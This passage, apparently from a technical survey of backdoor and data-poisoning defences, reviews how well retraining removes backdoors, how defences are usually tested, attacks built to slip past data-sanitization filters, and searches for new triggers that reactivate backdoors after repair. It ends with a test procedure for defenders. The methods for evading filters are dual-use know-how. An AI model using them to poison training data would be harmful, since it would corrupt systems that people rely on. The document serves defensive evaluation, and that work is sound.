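| Part retrained | Share of parameters | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embedding layer | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| MLP layers 7–27 | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| MLP layers 0–20 | 49.35% | 34.46% |
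| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| All MLP layers and the embedding layer | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

Allowing for about 20 points of ordinary error, retraining all the MLP layers removed most of the backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the early layers matter most. Their "early" and "late" sets each contain 21 of the model's 28 MLP layers and share 14 of them, so the comparison is really between the first seven layers and the last seven. The embedding layer had changed most, but retraining it achieved little, so the size of a change is a poor guide to where the backdoor is.

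This repair requires the training data without the poison, which the defender didn't have. Someone who has it can retrain the whole model and get the lowest attack success rate. Retraining only the early layers saves memory, but it saves less time because each training step still has to run through the whole model. The results come from one model and one kind of trigger.

### What researchers usually test

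The 183 papers that Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed appeared between 2018 and 2025, almost all at nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most papers used one to five attacks, and the five most popular attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

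The review is inconsistent about attackers who know the defence. According to its introduction, researchers almost never test against them, but by its own count about 58% of the papers consider one. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). A paper can consider such an attacker without testing the defence strongly, so the two statements may conflict less than they appear to.

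Abad, Krček and colleagues also ran about 2,800 experiments, using each defence's default settings. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, stopped the attacks without ruining the model. It left an ASR of at most 1% and a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, it left a clean accuracy of 12.6% even when the data contained no poison. A good result on one dataset may therefore be weak evidence of how a defence will perform on another, at least if the defender doesn't adjust the settings.

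### Evading several filters at once

In an early demonstration of what an informed attacker can do, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked linear classifiers protected by one of five filters. Two removed points too far from their class average, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class averages. The other three removed points with a high loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that didn't fit the main directions in which the data varies. Each filter removed 5% of every class.

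The attacks had no trigger and aimed to raise the overall error. Koh and colleagues used two ideas to get past the filters:

- They put the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and the model had a strong incentive to fit them all.
- They wrote some of the filters' rules as constraints, then searched for the most harmful points that satisfied them.

For two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker provably needs only two distinct points, one in each class, if the filter's limits are fixed and have a suitable shape. The attacker can submit many copies of each, adding a little random noise so that removing exact duplicates doesn't help.

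New attacks that poisoned 3% of the training data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%, and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The defences, which filter the training data, had stopped every existing attack they were tested against, so anyone who tested only those attacks would have thought the defences worked. One of the new attacks raised the error on the spam data to 17% in 27 seconds.

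Koh and colleagues tested the five filters one at a time, so their figures don't show how well all five would work together. Combining them would probably have helped little, because the attacks were designed to keep the same poisoned points within every filter's limits. Combining filters might help more if each one caught a different small share of the poisoned points.

The filter based on loss greatly reduced the damage when the attacker guessed wrong about the defender's training, either because the defender used a different loss function or because they stopped after one pass through the data. The attacks still worked against the other filters. These results give some support to the idea that poison designed to have normal losses will fail if the attacker doesn't know the defender's settings.

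The study does not address the danger that an attacker could place poison so that a filter removes especially useful clean samples. Similarly, uploading a copy of a sample can make some duplicate filters delete the original.

### New triggers for an old backdoor

A low ASR for the known trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other patterns that activate it. They first compute a model's average internal features for images with the trigger, subtract the average for the same images without it, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction d, which describes how the trigger shifts the features. For each picture, they then search for a slightly changed version x that makes this quantity large:

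−loss(f(x), t) + β × (φ(x) · d)

Here t is the attacker's label, φ(x) gives the features of x, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the model towards the attacker's label, and the second pushes the features in the same direction as the original trigger does. No pixel value may change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The researchers tested the original triggers and new ones on repaired CIFAR-10 models. After BAN, a method that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time and the new ones 74% to 87%. After Neural Attention Distillation, the original triggers worked 7% to 10% of the time and the new ones 63% to 85%. New triggers also often worked after the researchers fine-tuned the model on images with the known trigger and correct labels.

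These results may overstate how much of the backdoor survives, because small, carefully chosen changes can also fool unpoisoned models. In the same study, a standard search that ignored d, with pixel changes of at most 8, reached the attacker's label at least 97% of the time for three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10 models. Running the guided search on unpoisoned models would show how much of its success depends on the backdoor, but the main results don't include this comparison.

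There is better evidence that d captures something real, at least before repair. When the researchers moved clean images' features along d, the average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

The new triggers are also harder to use than a sticker on a road sign, because the attacker needs access to the repaired model and must run a new search for every image. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested only repairs to trained models. A defender who filters the data and trains from scratch has less reason to worry, if the filter removed enough of the poison. Someone who repairs a model should run a similar search on both the repaired model and a clean one and compare the results.

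### A test procedure

To test a set of defences, the defender can plant attacks in a copy of the dataset, apply all the defences in order, and test the final model. This shows how well the defences handle the planted attacks, but it can't show that the original data was clean. One attack can hide another from a filter, so the defender has to run the defences again on the original data before training the model they will use.

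1. **Hold some attacks back.** The defender uses one group of attacks to choose settings, such as the rejection threshold, and a different group for the final test. Alex and colleagues chose BaDLoss's threshold using the same CIFAR-10 attacks whose results they reported, so those results may be too optimistic. The second group should include new kinds of trigger, since a defence tuned on one patch will probably also stop a similar patch.
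2. **Run the defences without planted poison.** In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad, Krček and colleagues, average clean accuracy on unpoisoned data ranged from 82.4% with one defence to 3.6% with another. The second defence also had a low ASR on poisoned data, but the model was useless.
3. **Plant each attack alone, then all of them together.** Each attack should have the same number of samples both times. Neither test can replace the other, because BaDLoss stopped some attacks on GTSRB much better in combination than alone.
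4. **Use low and high poisoning rates.** As the rate rose from 0.5% to 20% on CIFAR-100, the ASR after Metasift rose from 8% to 68%, while the ASR after a defence called Trap and Replace fell from 27% to 18%. More poison also makes an attack stronger, so the defender needs the ASR without any defence at each rate.
5. **Repeat everything with several random seeds.** When Abad, Krček and colleagues ran the same test ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. If an attack survives in one training run out of five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it. Five tests have a 33% chance, and ten have an 11% chance.
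6. **Report the worst attack beside the average.** The report should also give each attack's ASR without a defence. An attack that never worked says nothing about the defence.
7. **Attack the whole set of defences with full knowledge of it.** The attacker should know every filter, threshold and training setting, and should look for poison that passes all the filters at once. The cheap attempts suggested earlier against BaDLoss, cover samples and adjusted poisoning rates, are a reasonable start.

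The sixth step matters because an average can look good when one attack still works. Suppose two defences leave these ASRs, in per cent, against the same seven attacks:

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 17 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 15 |
| Average | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Worst | 94.0 | 17.0 |

The averages are equal, but an attacker who knows about defence A will choose the seventh attack and succeed almost every time. The median, 2%, makes defence A look even safer. Adding 14 more attacks that it already stops, each with a 1% success rate, would lower its average to 5.7%, although the seventh attack would work as well as before.

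In tests by Li and colleagues, the average attack success rate after ANP was 9.74% when all ten triggers had the same target. Nine of the triggers succeeded at most 13.19% of the time, but the stripe pattern still succeeded 42.86% of the time.

The full procedure takes a lot of computing. Testing seven attacks, each alone and then all together, at two poisoning rates requires 16 poisoned datasets, and the unpoisoned dataset brings the total to 17. With five seeds, the defender must train 85 models with the defences and another 85 without them, before trying any adaptive attacks. This is manageable for CIFAR-10 but not for most large models. A defender with a large dataset could run the full procedure on a small subset, then repeat only the unpoisoned run, the combined attack and the worst single attacks on the full dataset. Some attacks that fail on the subset may still work on the full dataset,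 where the same poisoning rate means many more poisoned examples.
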